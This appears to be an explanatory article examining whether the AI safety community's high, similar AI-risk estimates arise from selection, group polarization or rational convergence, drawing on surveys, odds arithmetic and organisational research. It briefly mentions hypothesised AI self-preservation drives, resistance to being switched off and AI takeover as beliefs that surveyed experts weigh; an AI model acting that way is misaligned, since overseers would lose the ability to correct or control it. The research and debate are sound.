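# Group Polarization, Selection and the Similarity of AI Risk Beliefs

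## What selection, group polarization and rational convergence mean

The AI safety community consists of the people who work on, fund or regularly discuss preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), together with their organisations and forums. Its members tend to estimate a much higher risk of an AI-caused catastrophe than most AI researchers and professional forecasters do. There are three main explanations. People who already feared such a catastrophe may have joined the community and stayed, while others kept away or left (selection). Members may have talked mostly to one another and so moved further in the direction they already leaned (group polarization). Or they may have examined the same evidence and drawn the conclusion it supports (rational convergence).

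The community's average depends in part on who counts as a member. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *FAQ* on the surveys' method defines the community more narrowly, as people whose professional focus is reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. This excludes donors and daily forum readers whom the broad definition includes.

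### Risk estimates and their wording

A risk estimate, often written p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. Surveys word the question differently, so two people with identical views can give different numbers.

Questions about AI risk differ in the outcome they ask about. Someone who gives human extinction a 2% chance and permanent loss of human control without extinction another 15% will answer 2% if asked about extinction alone and 17% if asked about either outcome. Press accounts often drop this distinction, but *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian article on the latest AI Impacts survey, explains that the researchers' figures cover lasting disempowerment as well as extinction.

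*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which tested the effect of wording by giving respondents one of three versions of a question at random. One version asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI advances, another asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI systems, and a third set a limit of a hundred years. The medians were fairly steady, at 5% or 10%. But the question about loss of control drew slightly more answers above 10% than the general question (51% of respondents against 47%), even though it describes a narrower event, which cannot be more probable than the broader one that contains it. Chance could explain a gap of that size, since different people answered each version, but a difference of a few points between two surveys is still weak evidence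 that two populations disagree.

The assumptions built into a question matter more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a talk at Harvard the general question and told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely without outside intervention. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 50% likely if that assumption holds and 5% likely if it doesn't, and gives the assumption a 40% chance of holding. She would answer 50% to the Harvard question, but 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%, to the same question without the assumption.

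### Three histories of one hiking club

The members of a hiking club might all love hiking for any of three reasons. They may have loved it before they joined, while people who found it dull left. They may have joined with a mild liking that grew as they swapped reasons to like hiking and noticed that the keenest walkers were the most admired. Or they may have joined with no particular view, walked the same hills, and each found that the hills were excellent. A visitor would meet equally enthusiastic members in every case. To tell which explanation is true, the visitor would need to know what members thought before they joined, what the people who left thought, and whether the hills are any good.

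Selection is a change in a group's average belief that comes from who joins and who leaves, with no member changing their mind. Attrition is the part that comes from leaving. Suppose five people hold risk estimates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, an average of 25%. If the two least worried people leave, the average rises to about 37%. If the remaining three then talk and each raises their estimate by 5 points, the average reaches about 42%. Those last 5 points are within-person change, the difference between one person's estimates at two times. Pure selection involves no within-person change, so finding it shows that selection isn't the whole explanation. It does little to distinguish group polarization from rational convergence, since both involve people changing their minds.

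Group polarization is the tendency of group members to hold, after discussion, a more extreme version of the view the group leaned towards before it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea outside psychology. His *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) gives the example of opponents of the minimum wage, who are likely to become more opposed after talking to each other. His *Fragmentation and Cybercascades* reports that researchers have found the effect in more than a dozen countries. It is most likely to matter in enclave deliberation, which is discussion only among people who already largely agree. Psychologists mainly explain the effect with two theories. Persuasive-arguments theory holds that people shift because they hear new arguments that mostly favour their own side. The shift therefore depends mainly on the argument pool, which is all the arguments on a question that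 the members know between them. Social comparison theory holds that people adjust their opinions to match or slightly exceed the position the group values.

The effect also appears in judgments of probability. *Polarization*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, gives the example of groups rating the chance that a product will reach a sales target, from zero (no chance) to eight (certain). A group with a median of six before discussion will usually settle on seven, and a group with a median of three will usually settle on two.

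A group whose median estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is 10% thinks catastrophe is improbable, so under the sales-forecast pattern, discussion should lower its estimate. But the group may also think that AI is far more dangerous than the public realises, and discussing that view should raise the estimate. The prediction depends on which view the members think they are discussing, and the percentage alone does not show which.

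Rational convergence is agreement that people reach because they weighed the same evidence correctly. A researcher could in principle establish selection or group polarization by observing who joins, who leaves and who changes their mind. To establish rational convergence, she would also have to judge whether the arguments are good, a question on which the community and its critics disagree.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. All three explanations fit this finding. People who study the arguments may find them sound (rational convergence), only people who were already worried may study them (selection), or familiarity may come with years of conversation among worried people (group polarization). A survey taken at one moment cannot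 distinguish between these explanations.

The explanations are also compatible with one another. Members who reject a group's direction often leave, and Sunstein (2019) observes in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* that their exit can strengthen the polarization of those who remain. Both selection and within-person change appeared at the Harvard talk. The 89 people who completed both surveys arrived with a median answer in the 40–60% band, far above the usual answers of AI researchers, and their mean then rose by about 6 points. That rise is not a clean case of group polarization, because the audience had mostly listened to Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a co-author of the study, make the case for extinction risk and to a moderator raise objections. For the community as a whole, the sensible question is how much each process contributes.

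### Two meanings of polarization

In political commentary, "polarization" usually means that two camps, such as the supporters of two parties, agree on less and less. Writers on AI risk use the word this way too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), drawing on Field's survey, describes two polarized camps of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

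Group polarization can happen within a single group, without an opposing one. It can also widen the gap between two groups. If worried people talk among themselves and sceptics do the same, each side may grow more extreme. But two camps can also exist without any discussion, because people sorted themselves by opinions they had held for years. A gap between the AI safety community and its critics is therefore poor evidence of group polarization inside the community.

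### Average and spread

The claim that the community's estimates are high is about their average, while the claim that members think alike is about their spread, or how far apart the estimates are. Five people at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 75% have an average of 40%, and so do five people at 38%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 42%, but only the second group agrees in any useful sense.

An explanation of a group's average estimate may not explain the spread of its members' estimates. If a community attracts everyone whose estimate exceeds 10% and nobody else, its average will be high, but its members' estimates may still range from 11% to 99%. If a discussion raises every estimate by 5 percentage points, the average rises but the spread does not change. Members may also resemble one another in ways that a single probability does not capture, such as the scenarios they worry about or the research they think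 useful. People who weigh the same evidence correctly should reach similar answers only if they started with similar estimates, so rational convergence does not always produce a narrow spread.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times as probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Updating on the evidence means multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio.

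Suppose Ann gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, then learns something six times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Her odds go from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. Ben starts at 1%, or odds of 1:99. He learns the same thing, gives it the same weight, and arrives at 6:99, a little under 6%. Neither has made a mistake, yet the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 34. It takes much stronger evidence to bring them together. With a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000, Ann would reach about 99% and Ben about 91%. Shared evidence produces agreement when the evidence is overwhelming or when people began with similar odds. If their starting odds were similar because of who joined the group, then selection explains part of the agreement that one might attribute to the evidence.

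The rule also shows how a discussion can mislead honest people. Likelihood ratios multiply only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Ann might hear an argument with a likelihood ratio of 2, which should take her from 10% to about 18%. If she hears it from five friends and counts it as new evidence each time, she multiplies her odds by 32 and ends at about 78%.

Of the 35 people at the Harvard talk who changed their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this result, comparing the hypothesis that fits the data best with the hypothesis that moves up and down were equally likely. The ratio makes it very hard to believe that the upward drift was due to chance. But it compares only those two hypotheses, so it doesn't show whether people moved because the arguments were good or because they felt pressured by the occasion.

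### Why the cause matters to an outsider

Most people cannot assess the technical arguments about AI risk and have to decide whom to trust. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that non-experts can usually rely on expert consensus, but AI researchers' estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty. If the AI safety community agrees more closely, outsiders may be tempted to treat its agreement as the missing consensus.

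How strongly that agreement supports the case for high risk depends on how it came about, and likelihood ratios can quantify the difference. Suppose the outsider gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4, that the case is sound. If only worried people join the community, its members would very probably agree on high estimates whether or not the case was sound. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is then close to 1, and the outsider should stay near 20%. If agreement was three times more probable given a sound case, the odds become 3:4 and the probability about 43%. Group polarization would put the likelihood ratio somewhere between these two values, because members' initial leanings may carry information, while their further shift during discussion carries less unless the arguments they exchanged were good. Even under rational convergence, members' opinions are not all independent evidence,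 since a hundred people who read the same ten papers are mostly relying on the same information.

Selection explains why a group contains so many worried people, but not why they were worried before they joined. Some of them may have reasoned well on their own. People with low estimates deserve the same scrutiny. Kestin and Soares point out that career selection could bias AI researchers towards lower estimates of danger. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions in forecasting tournaments, also have their own community and shared habits of thought.

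Showing how a belief arose does not show that it is false. Assuming that it does is called the genetic fallacy. Someone who became a volcanologist because of a childhood terror of eruptions may be right that a particular mountain is about to erupt, and the way to find out is to examine the mountain. If selection or group polarization fully explained the community's agreement, that agreement would not be evidence about the risk, and an outsider would have to evaluate the arguments instead. The agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would give the outsider no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Lowering the estimate would take evidence that is more probable if the risk is small than if it is large.

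## How similar AI risk estimates are inside the AI safety community

In a February 2026 survey of leaders in the AI safety community, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. AI researchers' median answer to similar questions is 5% or 10%. But the leaders disagreed widely, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

### What AI researchers estimate

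The best-known figures for AI researchers come from the AI Impacts surveys. In 2023 Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The 1,321 who answered the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares report. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. (Nine people at 5% and one at 95% have a median of 5% and a mean of 14%.)

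AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Because many people answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can produce a jump of that size in the median. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024, the share was 51% across the three wordings combined, and 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance.

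These answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. The sample also probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers more recently, in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. "Somewhat plausible" could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another, so the poll cannot show whether the median has moved.

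### Objections to the wording

Some AI researchers think the AI Impacts questions produce alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did answer, but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

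Wording has large effects elsewhere in the same surveys. In 2024 the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the median date was 2098, and few people would defend a 56-year gap between such similar events.

Probabilities of extinction may be just as fragile. In an experiment discussed by AI Impacts, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies that nobody has repeated this result, as far as she knows, and that someone who really meant 0.0001% would type 0 or 1 into a percentage box, not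 5. Her second point is a good answer to the suggestion that people mistyped, but it is less convincing if people construct an estimate only when asked, because the same person might then sincerely answer 5% to one question and one in a million to another. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but she defends the surveys as evidence against the once common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

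Risk estimates also depend on the threshold for a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. But the examples of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

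O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI instead of asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, against 11% for malicious use. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud next year. But it shows that most AI researchers' main worry is something else, whereas members of the AI safety community have organised their work or giving around catastrophic risk.

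### Objections about who replied

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. Dietterich's refusal shows how this could happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation simply because she generally doesn't answer e-mails from strangers asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American that such surveys may therefore attract junior people and people keen to have their voices heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main AI ethics conferences.

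AI Impacts replies that most people could not have known they would face questions about extinction. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when they reached the extinction questions. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which roughly caps the share from the AI safety community. The most persuasive evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for the topic cannot have produced the overall median.

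Grace accepts that some researchers refuse because of their opinions, and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they make up about 10% of those who don't reply. If all of them would have answered 0%, and everyone else who didn't reply resembles the people who did, the share of invited researchers giving 5% or more would fall from about 50% to about 46%. This small change depends on the assumption about everyone else, and nobody knows what most of those people think. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, expert surveys may also over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Whether that would raise or lower risk estimates is unclear, since someone who expects powerful AI may expect great benefits, great dangers or both.

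If the critics are right that worried researchers are over-represented, the true median for AI researchers is lower than 5% or 10%. The AI safety community would then differ from the rest of the field even more than the surveys suggest.

### What safety researchers and community leaders estimate

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports that 44 people replied, or about 38%. He first asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do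 what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

This wording covers extinction and also futures in which people live well but fall far short of what was possible. One respondent who answered 50% to the question about AI systems would have said about 15% on a narrower reading. Even so, the answers varied widely. One person answered about 2% to both questions and another answered 98% and 96%. Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his question about safety research. Among the respondents who fitted that description, 11 of 19 (58%) did, which was less agreement than he had expected.

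Some of the disagreement was related to where respondents worked. One reader commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, noting that MIRI staff had given much higher estimates than other people.

The most recent survey took place before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people answered 70% or higher.

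The question did not mention AI, so the answers include other dangers. One respondent put most of the probability on events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Attendees also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be a bad outcome. A commenter on the results made the same distinction. They put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would lead to human extinction about 25% of the time. Together these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover.

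Another commenter complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a particular set of views, and guessed that those views represent perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group, as one would expect at an event about existential risk. A third commenter listed groups with different outlooks, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. If the summit under-represented these groups, opinion in the wider community is probably more varied than the survey suggests.

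Public statements from 2026 vary just as widely. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% but gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

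### A high average without a common estimate

Whether the leaders' estimates are more alike than those of AI researchers depends on the measure of spread. In percentage points, the leaders disagree more. The middle half of their answers covers 36 points. Among AI researchers in 2024, about a quarter answered 25% or more, so the middle half of their answers must fall between zero and roughly 25%.

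Measured in odds, the leaders' estimates can be less spread out than those of AI researchers. The middle half of the leaders' estimates runs from odds of about 1:6 to 1:1, a factor of six. If the middle half of AI researchers' estimates runs from 1% to 25%, for example, their odds run from 1:99 to 1:3, a factor of 33. Low estimates look close together on a percentage scale even when the people who hold them disagree about whether the danger is remote or serious.

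None of the 59 leaders gave an estimate below 5%, whereas at least half of the AI researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave 5% or less. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* calculated that in one forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The leaders agree much more closely about timing. The organisers asked when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The same commenter read the 2023 AI Impacts results as showing that the middle half of AI researchers' dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to beyond 2120. Full automation is a more demanding standard, and the AI Impacts answers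 are older, but these differences seem unlikely to explain why one group's range spans five years and the other's more than 75.

Members of the community largely agree that AGI is coming soon and that the risk is not negligible, but they disagree about how large the risk is. Some leaders think humanity will very probably avoid catastrophe, and others think it probably won't. Any theory in which members converge on a common estimate, whether through social pressure or shared evidence, has to explain why so much disagreement remains.

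### Familiarity and concern

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looks at the beliefs behind the estimates. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Instead of giving probabilities, they rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The answers formed two clusters, the tool view and the agent view of AI. People with the tool view tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. People with the agent view tended to think that AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two clusters are not sharply separate, because Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached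 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

Safety researchers differed greatly from academics and people in industry on some statements. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The averages were much closer on whether self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, at 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36 respectively. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered, far too few to show how similar safety researchers' views are.

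Field also asked how well participants knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Among participants familiar with the term, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

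Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the data fit the reverse explanation equally well, that scepticism may keep experts from becoming familiar with the research. For example, in a hypothetical group of 100 experts, 16 of the 20 who know the safety literature are concerned about catastrophe, compared with 32 of the 80 who don't know it.

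Reading the literature could have produced this pattern. Suppose 40 of the 100 people were concerned at the start, and 20 people came across the literature by chance, 8 of them already concerned. If reading it persuaded 8 of the other 12, then 16 of the 20 readers would now be concerned, while 32 of the 80 non-readers would still be concerned.

Concern could also have produced this pattern without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 48 of 100 people were concerned from the start. If 16 of them read the literature because they were worried, and 4 of the 52 unconcerned read it out of curiosity, a single survey would produce the same numbers.

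Two other findings count slightly against the idea that exposure to the subject is the main influence on people's estimates. Field gave each participant one of four short readings at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear effect on opinions. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who had thought about them less. Neither finding is conclusive, because Field's participants read for a few minutes rather than studying the subject for years, and people can think a lot about a subject without knowing its literature.

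## The case for selection: who joins and who leaves

The case for selection is strongest if people are sorted several times by how worried they are about AI before they become long-term members of the AI safety community.

### Five steps from outsider to member

A future member first has to notice the subject, and someone who finds the idea of dangerous machines silly probably won't finish an article about it. Next she has to find it urgent. An engineer who puts the risk at 20% has much more reason to change careers because of it than one who puts it at one in ten thousand. She then has to apply for a job, a course or a grant, an employer or funder has to choose her over other applicants, and she has to stay after joining.

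Modest preferences at each step are enough to produce a large majority, because they multiply. Suppose 15% of outsiders are worried about AI catastrophe, and a worried person is twice as likely as an unworried one to get through each of the five steps. A worried outsider is then 2⁵, or 32, times as likely to become a lasting member. The odds of being worried rise from 15:85 among outsiders to 480:85 among members, so about 85% of members are worried. Employers and funders account for only one of the five doublings, and nearly 60% of their applicants are already worried.

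An employer can filter applicants by their beliefs about AI risk without asking for anyone's p(doom). Many AI safety researchers and donors come from effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. A critic who had spent several years around these researchers described on the movement's forum how such filtering can happen. Conversations about a research plan often start by asking what threat the researcher has in mind, and the usual answer is some version of a very capable AI with the wrong goals taking over. Someone who expects the worst harm to come from discrimination against marginalised groups may think the question is misguided, and an interviewer may conclude that she hasn't thought about the problem.

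### A threshold and a gradual filter

Selection can have a large effect on a group's estimates. The effect is easiest to calculate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors. An estimate of 5% means odds of 1:19, or log-odds of −2.944. If outsiders' log-odds follow a normal distribution with its median at 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5, about two-thirds of outsiders have estimates between 1.2% and 19%.

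Suppose everyone whose estimate is above 20% joins the community, and nobody else does. The log-odds of 20% are −1.386, which is (−1.386 + 2.944) / 1.5, or about 1.04, standard deviations above the outsiders' median. About 15% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Half of this 15% are more worried than the median joiner, who is 1.44 standard deviations above the outsiders' median, with an estimate of about 31%. The standard deviation of the joiners' log-odds is only about 0.66, compared with 1.5 for the outsiders. Nobody changed their mind, but the joiners' median estimate is about six times the outsiders' and they agree far more closely.

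The leaders surveyed at the 2026 summit gave more widely spread estimates than the joiners under the threshold. No joiner's estimate is below 20%, and the middle half of their estimates runs from 25% to 43%. The middle half of the leaders' estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and the lowest was 5%.

A gradual filter comes closer. If each person's chance of joining is proportional to the odds they give to catastrophe, someone at 50% (odds of 1:1) is 19 times as likely to join as someone at 5% (odds of 1:19). This weighting moves a bell curve of log-odds up by the square of its standard deviation, here 2.25, without changing its width. The joiners' median is then 33%, and the middle half of their estimates runs from 15% to 58%. Selection can therefore produce both a high average and wide disagreement, which is roughly the pattern in the leaders' answers. The match doesn't prove that selection caused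 the pattern, since other assumptions about outsiders would give different numbers. But a high average alone is no reason to think that discussion had any effect.

### The attraction-selection-attrition model

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a similar process in companies. In his attraction-selection-attrition model (1987), people apply to organisations whose members resemble them, managers hire the applicants who resemble current staff, and misfits leave. Jackson and Chung's *The People Make the Place Complicated* (2008) quotes his view that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". Schneider expected the cycle to make staff increasingly alike, until the organisation became ingrown and resistant to change.

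Schneider's model is far more popular than the evidence justifies. In *Do the People Make the Place?*, Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cited it. They found 321 studies that based hypotheses on the model, 77 that tested any part of it, and one that directly tested whether the cycle makes an organisation's members more alike. Several studies also found that more homogeneous organisations performed better, though Schneider had feared the opposite.

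Some of the best evidence for selection comes from a German survey that followed the same workers from 2005 to 2017. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) used the survey to distinguish people who joined an occupation, left it or stayed. Workers with similar personalities joined similar occupations, and those who differed most from others in their occupation were more likely to leave. But people who stayed in similar occupations also grew more alike, so selection occurred alongside personality change.

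Research is mixed on whether people who differ from their colleagues are more likely to leave. In a 1991 study of 939 executives in 93 top management teams at American banks, executives who differed more from their teammates in traits such as age and education were more likely to leave. However, *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no relationship between how similar employees' personalities were and whether they left.

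*ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with the values of the companies' employees and senior managers. After allowing for the kind of work applicants wanted, it found no sign that they preferred companies that shared their values. This is a problem for Schneider, but less of one for the case about AI safety, where choosing the kind of work already involves a belief about risk. An accountant can work for a utility without believing anything in particular about electricity, but someone who looks for work preventing an AI catastrophe usually thinks that one is possible.

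Most of these studies are about personality or values, and a probability estimate is probably easier to change than either. Billsberry describes a study of a liberal American women's college, where many students from conservative homes adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance. A visitor who met only the final-year students might have concluded that the college attracted students who were already liberal.

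### Evaporative cooling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the community's most influential writers, argued that departures alone can make a group more extreme. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) notes that cults often become more fervent after a failed prophecy or a scandal. He suggests that the doubters may simply have left, whereas the usual explanation is that members who have given up a great deal for a belief cannot bear to admit a mistake, so they believe harder. The title refers to the way a gas cools as its fastest atoms escape, because they carry away more than their share of the energy. For example, when followers of the novelist Ayn Rand learned of her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many sided with him, and those who stayed with her were mostly the true believers. Similarly, a mailing list that Yudkowsky read moved to the left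 after a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting.

These are anecdotes, and Yudkowsky did not measure anyone's beliefs before or after a departure. He also expects that once the moderates have left, the remaining members will encourage one another and each become more fanatical, so his account is not purely about selection. The idea may be older than his essay. A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example* credits the political theorist Russell Hardin with an earlier version under another name.

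Members have worried about evaporative cooling in their own circles, and in December 2022 one argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that effective altruism was probably going through it. Whether it raises the AI safety community's average risk estimate depends on who leaves. Members who decide that the danger is small have an obvious reason to leave, but those who decide that catastrophe is nearly certain may also leave out of despair, which would lower the average. Nobody appears to have published a survey of former members that could show which kind of departure is more common.

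### What members say about selection

The critic who described the question about threats thinks selection is the main reason AI safety researchers in effective altruism share an outlook. In this account, the field attracts people to whom the danger feels immediate. They become senior, set the research agenda and fund work that fits their outlook, which attracts more people like them. Newcomers then begin to adopt the outlook too, and the cycle repeats. Every step is selection except the newcomers' change of mind, so even this account allows for some within-person change.

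The critic offered only personal impressions. A reader who had worked on AI safety outside effective altruism replied that colleagues there were more cautious about their claims and also worried about war, pandemics, inequality and the climate. The critic agreed that the description applied only to the effective altruist part of the field.

The survey evidence does fit the critic's observation that members often change their minds about details, such as whether AI would kill everyone or slowly take away human control, but rarely abandon the belief that AGI is coming soon and will matter enormously. If people join because of that broader belief, they should agree more about when AGI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be, and the summit leaders did. But they could also have reached similar timelines by watching the same rapid progress in AI, so the pattern doesn't favour selection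 over rational convergence.

Selection can also affect whose estimates count as expert. In a discussion on LessWrong, a forum long central to the community, one participant gave weight only to people who had shown they could reason seriously about strange futures. The participant could think of hardly anyone in that group who put the risk below 10%. Another participant replied that capable people who think the subject is unimportant will never bother to demonstrate this skill, just as someone who studies the distant future never bothers to prove her skill in tax policy. This participant also listed several researchers who probably put the risk below 10%.

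A related argument, which members have shared for years, is about long chains of reasoning. Suppose 1,000 people hear a five-step case for AI catastrophe, 70% of the listeners accept each step, and those who reject a step stop listening. At the end, 168 people remain, and all of them accept the whole case. If a sceptic who left at the third step returns to explain her objection, she will find that 70% of the people who considered that step accepted it. Believers can truthfully say that everyone who heard the whole case agrees with it and that most people reject any particular sceptic's objection, even though 83% of the original listeners rejected one of the steps. The same arithmetic would apply whether the case was sound or weak, so agreement among people who have studied a subject deeply is poor evidence when the unconvinced were free to stop.

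### What people believed before they joined

The most direct test of the selection view would be to record people's estimates before they had any contact with the community, then see who joined. The closest evidence is Kestin and Soares's survey of the audience at a Harvard talk. The audience arrived far more worried than most AI researchers and their views changed only a little during the talk, so whatever led them to attend explains much more of the gap than the talk does.

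That is good evidence for attraction, but attending a talk is very different from joining a field. Some of the audience may also have spent years reading about AI risk or arguing about it with friends. Their estimates on arrival would then partly reflect earlier discussion, and the survey could not separate its effects from a worry they had always had.

### Philosophers of religion

Philosophy offers a comparison, where most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion believe in God. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, and *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* puts the share who accepted or leaned towards atheism at 67%. In their first survey, in 2009, 70 of 101 philosophers of religion (69%) accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 295 of all 1,803 respondents (16%).

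Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) took it as evidence for theism, arguing that the specialists have studied the arguments most closely. *Interesting Discussion of the Results of Helen de Cruz's Recent Survey* (2012) records the main reply, that people who already believe choose the specialism and then judge its arguments generously. The disagreement closely resembles the one over AI experts, where those who know the safety literature best are also the most concerned.

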